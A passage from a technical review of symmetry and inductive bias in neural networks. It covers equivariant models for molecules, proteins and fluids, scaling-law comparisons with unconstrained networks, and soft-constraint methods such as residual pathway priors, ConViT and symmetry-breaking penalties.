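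An earlier paper on the same three cases, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), describes incorrect symmetry as "necessarily detrimental to learning". That is too strong if it refers to total error. The restricted regression learner also had a false constraint but was still more accurate at 200 and 500 examples, because the constraint reduced estimation error by more than it increased approximation error.

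The same paper reports that extrinsic symmetry can help. Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm, even though it creates no error floor if the model class is otherwise unrestricted.

Suppose the data consist of the points $-2$, $1$ and $3$, and only $-2$ has the label "no". A single threshold at 0 separates the labels. A classifier that is invariant to changes of sign uses only the distances from zero, which are 2, 1 and 3. No single threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3. The data don't contradict the symmetry, because they don't include the mirror image of any point, but imposing it leaves this small class of classifiers unable to fit the data.

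### Symmetries that hold only partly

Many symmetries hold only within limits. A 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6, but turned by 180 degrees it becomes a 9. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) analyses models whose symmetry covers only some transformations or holds only approximately.

If the data vary in $d$ dimensions and a symmetry accounts for $k$ of them, building that symmetry into the model reduces the main term in a bound on the gap between training error and true risk from about $n^{-1/d}$ to $n^{-1/(d-k)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With six dimensions, three of them due to the symmetry, and a million examples, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

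They then add a bound on the cost. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the transformations that the model respects exactly. For a finite set of transformations and enough data, the part of the combined bound that depends on $\lambda$ is

$$C^2\lambda^{2/k}+\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}$$

where $k$ now stands for the dimension of the set of transformations, $C$ depends on how sharply the true function can vary, and $C_1$ is another constant. The first term is approximation error, which grows as the model respects more transformations, and the second is the part of the estimation error that shrinks. Their sum is lowest at one particular $\lambda$. For $k=1$, this value is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so 32 times as many examples would halve the best amount of symmetry.

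Petrache and Trivedi conclude that a model does best when its symmetry matches that of the data. Their final formula gives limited support for this, because $C$ does not fall to zero when the true function is perfectly symmetric. The formula can therefore favour less than full symmetry even where full symmetry does no harm. An earlier step in the proof measures the mismatch between the model and the data, but a later simplification drops this measure. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that the bounds are not sharp, so the formula shows why there is a trade-off but can't be used to determine the right amount of symmetry for a given task.

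### Constraints that make training harder

The theory so far leaves out most of the optimisation error. A constraint can contain the right function and still make it harder to find. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss

$$(a^2+b^2-1)^2+0.1\big((a-1)^2+b^2\big)$$

The constraint $b=0$ is correct because it keeps the best solution, $a=1$, $b=0$, where the loss is zero. But if gradient descent starts at $a=-0.5$ and can only change $a$, it gets stuck near $a=-0.95$, where the loss is 0.39. With both weights free, that point is no longer a minimum, because any small change in $b$ lowers the loss. Gradient descent then moves around a ring-shaped valley to the best solution, where $b$ is zero again.

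Something similar may happen in equivariant networks, including those for molecules and other physical systems whose symmetry is known. Pertigkiozoglou and Chatzipantazis (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, report that such networks can be difficult to optimise and need careful tuning. They loosened the constraint during training and restored it by the end, and the resulting networks generalised better. The final networks were again equivariant, so a larger final model class cannot explain the gain. Training must have found a better function, which may have fitted the training data more closely or may have fitted it equally well but generalised better.

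*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) also attributes part of the difficulty to the complicated loss landscape of strictly equivariant networks. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) examines whether the constraint itself is the obstacle, using networks whose hidden layers respond to a transformation by permuting their units. It treats each one as a restricted version of a larger network, and suggests that designers may need to reconsider how the hidden layers represent the symmetry as well as loosen the constraint. If so, two networks with the same correct symmetry could differ in how easy they are to train.

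## Molecules and fluids, where the symmetry is known

A molecule's energy does not change when the molecule is rotated, shifted or reflected. These transformations form the group E(3). When the molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and keep their magnitude. Building this symmetry into a network adds no approximation error. In photographs, by contrast, a symmetry may hold only partly.

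Molecules and fluids are the hardest test for less constrained models because their symmetries are known. A model that builds in these symmetries has a correct constraint, so a less constrained model can do better only if that constraint has some other drawback, such as slowing down each training step or making a good function harder to find.

Much of the evidence concerns interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy $V$ of a structure from the positions $r_i$ of its atoms and their chemical elements. They are trained on the results of quantum-mechanical calculations and approximate them with a small fraction of the computation. The force on atom $j$ is $f_j = -\partial V/\partial r_j$, which points in the direction where the energy falls fastest.

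### What an equivariant network guarantees and what it costs

For every rotation $R$, an equivariant potential satisfies

$$V(Rr_1,\dots,Rr_N)=V(r_1,\dots,r_N),\qquad f_j(Rr_1,\dots,Rr_N)=R\,f_j(r_1,\dots,r_N)$$

This holds even for molecules unlike any in the training set, although it does not by itself make the predictions accurate.

Ordinary layers break the guarantee because rotating before a layer can give a different result from rotating after it. ReLU turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, and a quarter turn takes that to $(0,1)$. If the quarter turn comes first, the vector becomes $(1,1)$, which ReLU doesn't change. Designers therefore sort a network's internal values by how they change under rotation, into single numbers that stay the same, vectors, and larger objects called tensors. Multiplying each component of one 3D vector by each component of another gives nine products. These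 split into one number that rotation doesn't change (the dot product), a vector (the cross product) and five numbers that mix only with one another under rotation. Many equivariant networks combine their features through such tensor products, which need special layers and a lot of computation.

Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, avoid most of the extra computation that equivariant networks usually need. Their network predicts a small coordinate system for each atom from the geometry around it. When the molecule rotates, these coordinate systems rotate too, so positions measured in them stay the same and ordinary layers can process them. On QM9, a standard collection of small organic molecules, the network trained four to five times faster than Equiformer, a popular network built on tensor products. Some of the extra computation therefore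 comes from tensor products rather than from equivariance itself, though Equiformer was more accurate on all four properties they compared.

### How AlphaFold 3 dropped the constraint

The best-known model to give up built-in rotation symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 still had it, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper on that version, lists a new equivariant attention architecture among its innovations. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the symmetry was built in because, to a computer, a slightly rotated protein is an entirely different object. AlphaFold 2 handled rotation in its structure module, the part that produces the three-dimensional shape.

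AlphaFold 3 replaced that module with a diffusion module, described by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The new module receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to predict the true ones. To produce a structure, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. It works on raw coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing". Training applies random rotations and translations instead. In the initial stage of training, each structure supplies 48 noised samples per step.

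Abramson and colleagues replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module mainly for simplicity. AlphaFold 3 had to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and the old module's coordinate frames, designed for amino acids, were awkward for general molecules. They had also noticed that removing most of the module's complexity lowered accuracy only modestly. They found that the new architecture did not need equivariance and left it out.

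AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised tools in nearly every category, but it isn't a controlled test of equivariance because the rest of the network, the training data and the method of producing structures also changed. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review for biologists, says the new structure module abandoned almost everything people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

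On a benchmark of proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong chirality, meaning that part of a molecule came out as its mirror image. A network equivariant only to rotations and shifts could make the same mistake, so this error rate is little evidence of whether dropping that constraint made the model less accurate.

Molecular Conformer Fields, a 2023 generator of molecular shapes, did without equivariance before AlphaFold 3. Santos-Escriche and colleagues name several other models that rely on augmentation, including TransIP, which predicts forces, and TABASCO, which generates molecules.

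### Which symmetries a network can learn

These "unconstrained" models usually have some symmetries built in. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry from augmentation. They assume the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

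| Symmetry | Copies needed | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | $30!$, about $3\times10^{32}$ | built in |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångström wide | 1,000,000 | built in |
| Rotations | 20,000 | built in or learned |
| Mirror image | 2 | built in or learned |

Learning the symmetry under reordering of atoms from data is infeasible, while symmetry under shifts takes very little extra work to build in, because the network only has to use the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours. The main dispute is therefore about whether to build in rotational symmetry.

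But the estimate for rotations is too low. It counts only the positions on a sphere that one atom, 4 ångström from the centre, can take. A rotation can also turn the other atoms about the line from the centre to that atom. Including these turns at the same resolution multiplies the count by about 250, to 5 million, which is more than the count for shifts. The count alone therefore can't explain why networks can learn rotations. Another reason, given by Bigi and colleagues, is that large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The architecture may also help, since attention can easily compute scores that rotation doesn't change.

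### Too little data or too little compute

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran one of the cleanest comparisons in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, with each object's surface divided into triangles. A network had to predict the next positions from the positions at two earlier moments. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that had E(3) equivariance built in but was otherwise as similar as they could make it. Both networks ignored the order of the triangles and moved each object as a rigid body, so they differed mainly in how they treated space.

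With practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied training compute $C$ from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations and fitted the best achievable error:

$$L_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

By the formulas, the plain transformer's error is 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at the low end of this range and 1.8 times at the high end. The two exponents agree within their uncertainty, so this narrowing may not be real. By its formula, the plain transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error, so it would need roughly 13 times as much to match the equivariant transformer.

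That figure counts theoretical operations, though. Two models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant code made especially poor use of the hardware. A thirteenfold reduction in operations could therefore shorten training by much less. Brehmer and colleagues argue that the theoretical count is still the better guide to what optimised code could achieve.

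Another series of experiments held compute at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the amount of data. With less data, the plain transformer fell further behind the equivariant one. Training on randomly transformed copies of the data (augmentation) closed most of this gap, and after thousands of passes through a small dataset the augmented transformer was as accurate as the equivariant one. With enough data for a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network remained more accurate.

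So augmentation can make up for a lack of data but not for a lack of compute. When every example is new, the plain transformer already sees plenty of orientations, but its training time is limited, and it must use some of that time to learn that orientation doesn't matter. On a small dataset, the equivariant network probably learns all it can early in training, which gives the plain transformer time to catch up.

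The best way to divide additional compute between parameters and training examples also differs between the two networks. Under the fitted laws, a tenfold increase in compute is best used by doubling the plain transformer's parameters and training it on five times as many examples, whereas the equivariant network needs nearly five times the parameters and twice the examples. A comparison at a single model size or training length can therefore disadvantage either network.

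### One architecture with and without the symmetry

Gerhartz and colleagues made an even closer comparison, keeping the architecture and all other settings the same. Their equivariant network predicts a separate coordinate system for each atom. In the other version, every atom in a molecule gets the same random coordinate system, so the network has no built-in equivariance and trains on randomly rotated molecules. They trained both versions on varying fractions of QM9 to predict the strength of a molecule's dipole moment and the energy of one of its electron orbitals.

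The equivariant version's error fell faster as data increased, as theory would suggest. With little data, however, the augmented version was sometimes more accurate, although a correct constraint is usually expected to help most when examples are scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible explanation is that random rotations also discourage memorisation. The equivariant network trained for 600 passes on effectively the same examples, because a molecule's orientation made no difference to it, while the augmented network received each molecule in a new orientation every time.

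Results on liquid crystals fit the usual expectation better. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, Navarro and Wilkinson (2026) trained networks to measure, from synthetic images, how strongly rod-shaped molecules line up. They built rotational symmetry into the equivariant networks, in steps from 90 degrees down to 1.4 degrees. These networks had lower errors than unconstrained networks with about the same number of parameters, whether or not the unconstrained networks were trained with augmentation, and finer steps gave lower errors.

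Comparing networks with the same number of parameters favours equivariant ones, because they use each parameter more often. In the collision experiments, the equivariant transformer performed about 61 operations per parameter for each training triangle, compared with 6 for the plain one. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ tenfold in computation.

### Turbulence and the value of neighbouring points

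A study of turbulent flow shows how much this choice of measure matters. Simulations usually can't resolve the smallest eddies, so they calculate the large ones and estimate the effect of the rest with a formula called a closure. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to act as closures for flow through a channel. The physical laws are the same in every orientation, but the simulation's cubic grid reduces this symmetry to the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself.

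They compared pointwise networks, whose input is how the velocity changes at a single point, with nonlocal ones, which also take input from the surrounding points. Each kind had an equivariant version and a version trained on rotated copies of the data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true stress on parts of the flow left out of training, where 1 would be perfect.

| Closure | Parameters | Near the wall | Centre of the channel |
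|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, equivariant | 21,445 | 0.517 | 0.647 |
| Pointwise, augmented | 21,765 | 0.533 | 0.655 |
| Nonlocal, equivariant | 46,872 | 0.760 | 0.874 |
| Nonlocal, augmented | 95,429 | 0.700 | 0.814 |
| Clark's formula, no training | – | 0.491 | 0.633 |

Equivariance helped the nonlocal network, even with half as many parameters, but gave the pointwise one no advantage. The networks ranked the same when applied to a different part of the channel or to a more turbulent flow. McConkey and colleagues think the velocity gradient at one point contains too little information to determine the stress. If so, an inductive bias can't help much, since it can only help a learner choose among functions of the inputs it has.

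McConkey and colleagues also found that the equivariant nonlocal network did better than the ordinary one at every amount of training data they tried. But above about 600,000 parameters, the ordinary network reached a lower error. They consider this unimportant because a simulation evaluates the closure at every grid point and so needs a small network.

But running time is what limits a simulation, and the ordinary network reached a lower error than the equivariant one at equal running time. Better code might change this, since equivariant convolution hasn't had the years of optimisation that ordinary convolution has. McConkey and colleagues trained each network only once, so the small differences between the pointwise networks may well be due to chance.

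### Scaling laws that favour symmetry

For molecules, the strongest case for built-in symmetry comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that error $L$ falls as a power of compute $C$, with $L = F\,C^{-\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ differed greatly between architectures, unlike in the collision experiments.

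| Network | Geometric features | Exponent $\gamma$ | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | unconstrained | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 6 times |

A message-passing network repeatedly updates the values it stores for each atom, using information from nearby atoms. If these laws continue to hold, the gap between the first row and the others will widen as compute grows. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical chips, even though equivariant operations are slower.

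Augmentation did not change the plain network's exponent. When the network was trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent of 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew. Adding five rotated copies of each structure to every training step multiplied the compute by six without improving the exponent. Averaging predictions over several rotations at test time lowered the error only by a constant factor.

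Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover symmetry by itself, especially at large scale. The table supports an explanation based on richer geometric features at least as well. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. Within eSEN, the exponent rose further when they allowed higher-order tensors without changing the symmetry. Richer features must therefore account for much of the difference.

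The size of the effect is further evidence for this. A structure with 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. If symmetry helped only by reducing the number of dimensions, the exponent should barely change. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also notice this and suggest that symmetry must do more than reduce dimensions.

### An unconstrained model that keeps up

Bigi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result with PET, a network that runs a standard transformer on each atom's neighbourhood and has no built-in rotation symmetry. They trained a version with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials and tested it on Matbench Discovery, which measures how well a model identifies stable crystals.

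In the June 2026 version of the paper, PET is level with the best openly available models on that benchmark. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed crystals and false alarms, was 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN and 0.906 to 0.921 for three others. PET had the lowest error of the five on a measure based on how crystals vibrate, at 0.119 against eSEN's 0.170. These results use predictions averaged over many rotations, although the averaging noticeably changed only the predicted atomic positions.

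A smaller PET did even better on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven parts of the test set, and its force errors were lower on five. PET made three times as many training passes as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models used about the same total compute, because each PET pass takes less, but they had to infer eSEN's compute from how fast it runs.

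Since eSEN appears in both studies, the disagreement must come largely from the unconstrained networks and their training. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network that got worse as they added layers, and they left out plain transformers because training was unstable. Their models had to fit on one chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and most were trained for a single pass through the data. PET is a much stronger unconstrained model and had more training in which to learn the symmetry. Early comparisons of ViTs with CNNs had a similar weakness, because they used an outdated CNN.

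### When approximate symmetry is good enough

How much a small symmetry error matters also depends on how people use the prediction. AlphaFold 3 can return a protein in any orientation. Its accuracy measures either compare distances between atoms or first align the predicted structure with the true one, so the network doesn't need to treat all orientations identically.

A simulation of moving atoms is more demanding, because small errors can add up over many steps. Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the structure at random before each step, which adds almost no computation and prevents the errors from always being in the same direction.

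Crystals are harder still, since their symmetry is often what researchers want to know. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures, moving the atoms until the forces nearly vanished. At a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångström, only 70% of the relaxed crystals still had their original symmetry, compared with 88% at 0.1 ångström. Most of the distortions are tiny, but they could still cause errors in software that selects its next calculation based on the detected symmetry.

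Exact symmetry can also hide an instability. Titanium atoms can form a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. In the perfect arrangement the forces on the atoms cancel, so an equivariant model leaves them where they are. PET's small errors moved the structure into a more stable one. This helps in a search for stable materials, but anyone who wants to study the cubic form has to impose its symmetry by hand.

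Energy conservation is a harder constraint to give up. A network can predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the energy, which makes it two to three times faster. But the forces may then not correspond to any energy, and Bigi and colleagues know of no simple augmentation that would train the network to avoid this. When PET predicted forces directly, only 16% of the relaxed crystals kept their symmetry at the strict tolerance, although averaging over rotations raised this to 77%. Its predictions of crystal vibrations were also less reliable. Bigi and colleagues therefore use direct forces to speed up pretraining of the large model, then fine-tune it with forces calculated from the energy.

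## Turning hard constraints into adjustable preferences

PET's designers left energy conservation out of pretraining and imposed it at the end. Designers can also keep a constraint throughout training but weaken it to a preference that enough data can override. Wilson did this with a polynomial by penalising high powers. In a neural network, designers can build the preference into the layers, the starting weights, the training objective or the examples.

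### A constrained layer plus an unconstrained one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, replace each constrained layer with two layers side by side. The first, with weights $A$, can only represent functions that have the chosen symmetry. The second, with weights $B$, is an ordinary fully connected layer. Both receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Training minimises the usual loss plus

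$$\frac{\|A\|^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{\|B\|^2}{2\sigma_b^2}$$

The designer normally makes $\sigma_b$ much smaller than $\sigma_a$, which penalises weights in $B$ more heavily. The unconstrained layer then mostly learns what the constrained one can't fit.

In probabilistic terms, the combined weights $A+B$ follow a bell curve with covariance

$$(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)\,QQ^\top+\sigma_b^2\,PP^\top$$

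where $QQ^\top$ selects the part of the weights that respects the symmetry and $PP^\top$ the part that breaks it. The symmetric part always has the larger variance, because $B$ can produce symmetric weights too. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the prior favours symmetry even if $\sigma_b$ is larger than $\sigma_a$. That is true, but the preference can become negligible: if $\sigma_b$ is ten times $\sigma_a$, the two variances differ by 1%.

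Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ plus noise, and its designer believes that swapping the inputs makes no difference. This belief is slightly wrong, because the true weights are 3 and 2. If the inputs are independent and the inputs and noise have variance 1, the hard constraint $w_1=w_2$ keeps both fitted weights near 2.5, however many examples there are. A soft preference instead gives $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variances $\sigma_a^2=100$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.01$. After $n$ examples, the fit then recovers about $n/(n+100)$ of the true difference between the weights. The fitted weights are on average 2.54 and 2.45 after ten examples, 2.75 and 2.25 after 100, and 2.95 and 2.05 after 1,000.

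Finzi and colleagues tested the method on predicting the inertia of five point masses and the motion of a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network was nearly as accurate as one with the hard constraint. When the symmetry was approximate, as when wind pushed the pendulum to one side, the soft network did better than both the constrained and unconstrained networks. When they deliberately specified the wrong symmetry, the soft network matched the unconstrained one, while the constrained network could not make accurate predictions.

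They also used convolution as the constrained layer. The table gives the classification error on CIFAR-10 and the squared error on four regression tasks. For the regression tasks, they arranged non-image inputs as small images.

| Task | Fully connected | Residual pathway | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Energy | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
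| Pendulum | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The first row clearly shows the effect of changing inductive bias without changing expressivity. The networks in the first two columns can represent the same functions, but a preference for convolution cuts the error by two thirds. The wrong preference was harmful on the energy task, where the soft network's average error was nearly twice that of the fully connected one, although results varied a lot between runs.

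The method was less reliable for simulated robots. In predictions of movement 100 steps ahead, it reduced the relative error from 3.9% to 2.75% for a swimming robot but raised it from 16% to 20% for a four-legged one. Training these models took about 45 minutes instead of 15. Training became unstable when a simulated humanoid had to learn by trial and error. The designer also has to specify how every input transforms, including joint angles and velocities, which Finzi and colleagues warn is error-prone.

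Pertigkiozoglou and Chatzipantazis use a similar sum of layers to relax the constraint temporarily. They vary the strength of the unconstrained part on a schedule and then remove it, so the final network is no larger than usual.

### Attention that starts out as convolution

In *ConViT* (2021), d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues put the preference into the starting weights. They start from Cordonnier and colleagues' construction, in which each attention head looks at one fixed offset, and let each head mix this positional attention with the ordinary kind:

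$$A_{ij}=\big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,\text{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)+\sigma(\lambda)\,\text{softmax}_j(v\cdot r_{ij})$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key of patches $i$ and $j$, $r_{ij}$ encodes their relative position, and $v$ sets where the head focuses its attention and how narrowly. The gate $\sigma(\lambda)=1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$ lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own $\lambda$. All heads start at $\lambda=1$, so position initially supplies 73% of the attention weight.

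An earlier version added the two scores inside a single softmax. It learned quickly at first but ended up less accurate, because the large positional scores outweighed the content scores. Mixing after the softmax prevents this.

The table compares ConViT with DeiT, the ViT with an improved training recipe, on fractions of ImageNet. Both models made more passes through the smaller training sets, so every training run processed the same total number of images.

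| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 |

The gain shrinks as data increase, as one would expect if images can replace the bias. (ConViT-S has 27 million parameters and DeiT-S 22 million, which may explain part of the gain.)

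During ConViT's training, the average gate fell in every layer that had one. In layers 6 to 10 it fell almost to zero, so these layers ended up attending by content alone. In the first five layers, some heads kept a high gate and continued to use position. The model's attention spread out over the image but remained more local than DeiT's.

Convolution accounts for only part of ConViT's advantage over DeiT. When trained on 10% of the images, ConViT reached 59.7% accuracy and a slightly smaller DeiT reached 47.8%. A ConViT with random starting positions and gates fixed at one half still reached 54.6%, so the convolutional start and the learned gates together add 5.1 of the 11.9 points. The other 6.8 points come from giving the heads direct access to relative position. However, a version whose first ten attention layers stayed frozen as convolutions also did well, reaching 54.3%.

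ConViT is slower than DeiT, with the small version processing 305 images per second compared with 587 for DeiT-S. It is also unclear how well the gates work on images where locality is a bad assumption. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the example of QR codes, where neighbouring pixels don't help to predict one another. The main ConViT experiments used photographs, for which locality is a good assumption.

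### Learned masks and fixed mixtures

*IBiT* (Giri, 2025) multiplies the attention weights by a learned mask instead of adding a positional term. The mask initially favours nearby patches. A full mask for 196 patches would need 38,416 numbers, but a mask that imitates a convolution has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one step. Shifting the rows back aligns the patterns, so two narrow tables totalling 3,528 numbers can represent a 3 by 3 pattern. Training can change all of these numbers, and the later layers kept less of the initial pattern than the early ones.

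With 6 million parameters, IBiT reached 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for ConViT and 72.2% for DeiT. But Giri trained this IBiT without CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another. With CutMix, IBiT scored 72.2%, only 0.7 points above Giri's own run of DeiT. Giri attributes the lower score to CutMix interfering with the masks, but the comparison doesn't include a DeiT trained without CutMix. A network this small might do better without CutMix even if it has no masks.

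Hybrids combine convolution and attention in proportions that the designer fixes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, do this in two ways. Within an attention layer, they add a learned number $w_{i-j}$ to each score, which depends only on the offset between two positions:

$$y_i=\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i\cdot x_j+w_{i-j}\big)\,x_j$$

The network can therefore weight a neighbour by its position, its content or both. It also uses convolution alone in some stages and attention in the others.

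To choose the proportions of convolution and attention, Dai and colleagues trained five layouts of similar size without augmentation. On ImageNet, layouts with more convolutional stages generally had a smaller gap between training and test performance, and a ViT-style network had by far the largest gap. On more than 300 million images, the two best layouts had one or two convolutional stages followed by attention. Even on the training data, they did better than both the all-convolutional layout and the ViT-style network, which had the fewest constraints. Dai and colleagues suspect that the ViT-style network loses too much information by cutting the image into large patches at the start.

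CoAtNet uses two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages, because this layout transferred better to ImageNet. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the largest CoAtNet reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M, which has over 20 times as many images. A better training recipe may explain part of this reduction in data. Unlike ConViT's heads, CoAtNet's convolutional stages cannot turn into attention during training, even if attention would fit the data better.

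*Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) describes another hybrid, CvT, which uses convolutions to compute the queries, keys and values.

### Learning from a convolutional teacher

A network can also acquire a bias from another network's answers. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, train a transformer, the student, on both the true label $y$ and the label $y_t$ that an already trained teacher gives to the same picture:

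$$\tfrac12\,\text{loss}(\text{student},y)+\tfrac12\,\text{loss}(\text{student},y_t)$$

The student has an additional learned vector, the distillation token, which exchanges information with the patches and predicts the teacher's label. A second vector predicts the true label, and the final prediction combines both predictions. Trained without a teacher, the model reaches 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

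| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (a transformer) | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| RegNetY-4GF (a CNN) | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| RegNetY-8GF (a CNN) | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF (a CNN) | 82.9% | 83.1% |

The weakest CNN was a better teacher than a more accurate transformer, and its student was 2.7 points more accurate than the CNN itself. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the CNN's inductive bias, though they find this difficult to establish formally. The CNN disagreed with its student on 10.2% of images, compared with 13.3% for a transformer trained without a teacher. This is weak evidence of inherited bias, since copying a teacher's labels should increase agreement whatever else the student learns. A CNN may also be a more informative teacher simply because it makes different mistakes from a transformer.

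d'Ascoli and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that a DeiT distilled from a CNN had more local attention than one trained on labels alone, so at least some locality seems to carry over. The price is that someone has to train the teacher first and then run it on every training picture.

### Penalties for breaking a symmetry

A penalty in the training objective leaves the architecture alone. REMUL, a method from Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, minimises

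$$\alpha\,\text{loss}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\text{loss}\big(f(Tx),T'y\big)$$

where $T$ is a random rotation of the input and $T'$ the matching rotation of the target. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary data augmentation. The second term doesn't measure symmetry alone, since a perfectly equivariant network with wrong predictions would still pay it. In practice, a larger $\beta$ did make networks more equivariant.

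The best $\beta$ depended on the task. For particles moving under Newton's laws, a high value worked best and made the transformer competitive with GATr, an equivariant transformer. For recordings of a person walking, an intermediate value was best, because gravity makes the vertical direction special and full rotational symmetry is therefore a wrong assumption. On this task, GATr had an error of 0.101, an ordinary transformer 0.052 and the transformer with the penalty 0.050, so dropping the hard constraint accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Among simpler networks on the same task, the penalty gave an error of 0.060, while residual pathways gave 0.070, slightly worse than using no symmetry (0.068).

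A low $\beta$ also gave the best results on most of the eight small molecules tested. This may be because training and test examples share similar orientations, which an unconstrained network can exploit. Augmentation with random rotations would remove that advantage, and it did raise the error on most of the molecules. Elhag and colleagues suggest instead that molecules such as aspirin may be too asymmetric for equivariant models. That can't be right as stated, because the laws of physics are the same in every orientation, whatever the molecule's shape.

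Orb-v3, a family of interatomic potentials, uses a penalty that measures the symmetry directly. Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, multiply the atomic positions $r$ by a rotation $R$ that initially does nothing, and compute how fast the predicted energy $E$ would change if the structure began to turn:

$$\Delta=\frac{\partial E(rR)}{\partial G}\Big|_{G=0},\qquad R=e^{G-G^\top}$$

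Training penalises the squared size of $\Delta$, which is zero for an invariant model. Gruver and colleagues used a similar quantity, the Lie derivative, for measurement. Models that calculate forces from the energy already compute the necessary gradients, so the penalty adds almost no computation.

The penalty made the predicted energies about five times steadier under rotation, but not exactly invariant. This matters for a common shortcut in calculating thermal conductivity, which uses a crystal's symmetry to skip some computations. The shortcut raised the error score from 0.222 to 0.868 without the penalty, but only from 0.232 to 0.365 with it. MACE, an equivariant model, scored 0.412 with or without the shortcut.

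Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a similar gradient penalty but could not keep training stable. Adding rotated copies to each training step had not improved the plain network's compute exponent, but it did make the network's error fall slightly faster with more data.

### Pretraining on formal languages

Training on suitable examples may instil a bias that no one can write as a symmetry. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) train language models on formal languages before any natural text. A formal language is a set of strings that follow explicit rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Learning to match brackets trains a model to link distant items, which sentences also require.

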